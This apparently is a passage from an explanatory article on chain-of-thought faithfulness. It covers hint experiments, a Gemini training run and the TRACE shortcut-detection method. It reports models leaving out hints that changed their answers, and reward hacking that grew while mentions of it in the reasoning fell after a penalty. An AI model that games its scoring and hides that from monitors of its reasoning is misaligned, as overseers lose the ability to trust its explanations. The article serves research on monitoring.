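Young offers three possible reasons for the difference. The new hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judges may have applied different standards. The experiment changed all of these at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, in at least a quarter of cases in both results, R1 left out something that had changed its answer.

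An omission does not make the rest of the explanation false. A hint may lead a model to reconsider an option, find an argument for it and choose it because of that argument. Young cites Zaman and Srivastava for the related point that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The experiment therefore shows that the explanation was incomplete, but not that the model made up its reasons.

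The hints in Young's study all pointed to wrong answers, but a false positive requires a right answer. Young writes that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Part of that gap could arise because a model given a helpful hint may have solved the puzzle by itself and had no need to mention the hint. But if the pattern holds more widely, chains of thought will reveal outside help least often when the answer is correct.

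References to the hint are more common in the chain of thought than in the shorter answer that follows it. Using a simple keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though some of it may only be brevity. In either case, a user who reads the answer alone gets little warning about the hint.

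### A penalty on what the model writes

Training can make a chain of thought less informative. Developers use rewards and penalties to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

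Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number grew in line with the signs of hacking. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have found these totals:

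| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The reader would conclude that the model had improved slightly, although it had become worse. The 61% refers to how often certain words appeared, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. The model may have discussed a shortcut more briefly or in different words.

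In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it comes from a single small run. Removing the penalty may not always be enough to get models to mention hacks. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models by rewarding outcomes, the models learned to exploit hints but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

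The earlier counts of false positives may therefore have missed some guesses. Ren and colleagues' judges could flag a guess only if it showed in the written solution, so a model that guessed but wrote a convincing derivation would have passed. A model's admission that it took a shortcut is fairly strong evidence that it did, but the absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that it didn't, especially after training that penalised admissions.

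### Whether the explanation leads to the answer

One check is to hide the answer and see whether a reader can work it out from the explanation. If the reader reaches a different answer, either something outside the explanation must have influenced the choice or the test-taker made a mistake at the end. In the ConceptARC study, the models' grids nearly always followed their stated rules, so those explanations would pass.

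Passing shows only that the explanation supports the answer. The students in Weinlader and colleagues' study would have passed with explanations they did not believe, because "target 1 is closer" supports the option that target 1 is hit first.

Researchers can also test whether a language model's answer depended on its written explanation. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The explanation affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

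A newer method, TRACE, uses the same idea to look for shortcuts. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), an article from a machine-learning research centre in Munich, explains how it works. The researchers stop the chain of thought at several points, make the model answer immediately, and measure how often it succeeds. They repeat this several times at each point and plot the success rate against the share of the reasoning the model had completed. The area under the curve is large if the model succeeds early. Two invented models illustrate this:

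| Share of the reasoning completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 15% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 0.47 |
| Second model | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 0.88 |

Two models can get the same score even when one hardly needed its chain of thought. MCML reports that models using shortcuts succeeded much earlier on maths and coding tasks than models that worked through the problem, and that TRACE detected hidden shortcuts more reliably than methods that monitor the text.

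A model may answer early without taking a shortcut, because the question is easy or because it knows the fact and writes out a justification as its developers trained it to. TRACE therefore shows that the later steps were unnecessary, but not what the model used instead. It could also miss a shortcut that the model takes only near the end of its reasoning.

### Whether it predicts answers to altered questions

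An explanation also implies how the test-taker would answer other questions. A student who cites Newton's third law when the car and truck move at constant speed should still say the forces are equal when both are speeding up. If the student now says the car pushes harder, the third law was probably not the real reason for the first answer.

The hint experiment is a check of this kind. If a chain of thought gives only biological reasons for choosing B, the model should also choose B when the prompt doesn't mention the professor. In the cases Young counted, the model had chosen a different answer without that mention.

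A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the student was less likely to get the new question right some other way. With the rates from the earlier FCI example (95% correct with understanding, 30% without, and half the class in each group), one correct answer makes it 76% likely that the student used the law. A second would raise this to 91%, provided luck on one question did not affect the other. If the new question is so similar that the same mistake leads to the right answer again, a correct answer adds no evidence that the student used the law.

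Failed predictions are harder to interpret. Many of Schecker and Gerdes' students changed their answer when a golf ball became a football. Their explanation for the golf ball may still have been accurate, and the football may have prompted a different idea. Models can be inconsistent in the same way. *PotARCin* found cases where models wrote a correct program for a puzzle and then failed to follow it. An altered question can therefore show that an explanation doesn't generalise, but not necessarily that it was false when the test-taker gave it.

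### Whether readers agree about what it means

An explanation is weak evidence if two readers interpret it differently. Weinlader and colleagues had two people sort the students' explanations independently, then resolve every disagreement through discussion. Weinlader and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed before the discussion. Savage and Rebello's study had no such check on the categories that GPT-4o assigned.

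Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the reader can matter. Three automatic methods judged the same 10,276 chains of thought from the hint experiment:

| Method | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a vote by three language models on the remaining cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The differences were largest for hints that gave the professor's opinion. The second method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%, with agreement (kappa) of only 0.06. Only the second method counted 883 of the cases, and only Claude counted two. For hints about the automatic grader, kappa was 0.42.

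Such a lopsided result suggests the methods were measuring different things. The keyword search looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. If a chain of thought mentions the professor and then argues for B on other grounds, the keyword search would count it, but Claude might not. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so the study can't show which method was more accurate.

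The method also changed which models looked most open about their reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the second method and seventh with Claude as the judge. A rank correlation of 0.67 allows large changes like this one, although Young had called the rankings stable in *Lie to Me*. The gap between 39% and 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 may therefore reflect the judges as much as the model.

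High agreement between readers would make the counts more dependable, but readers can agree completely about what an explanation means even when it had nothing to do with how the answer was reached. Physicists would all understand the claim that the closer target gets hit first, but they would need the students' ratings to learn that none of the 14 students who offered it thought it was the most likely answer.
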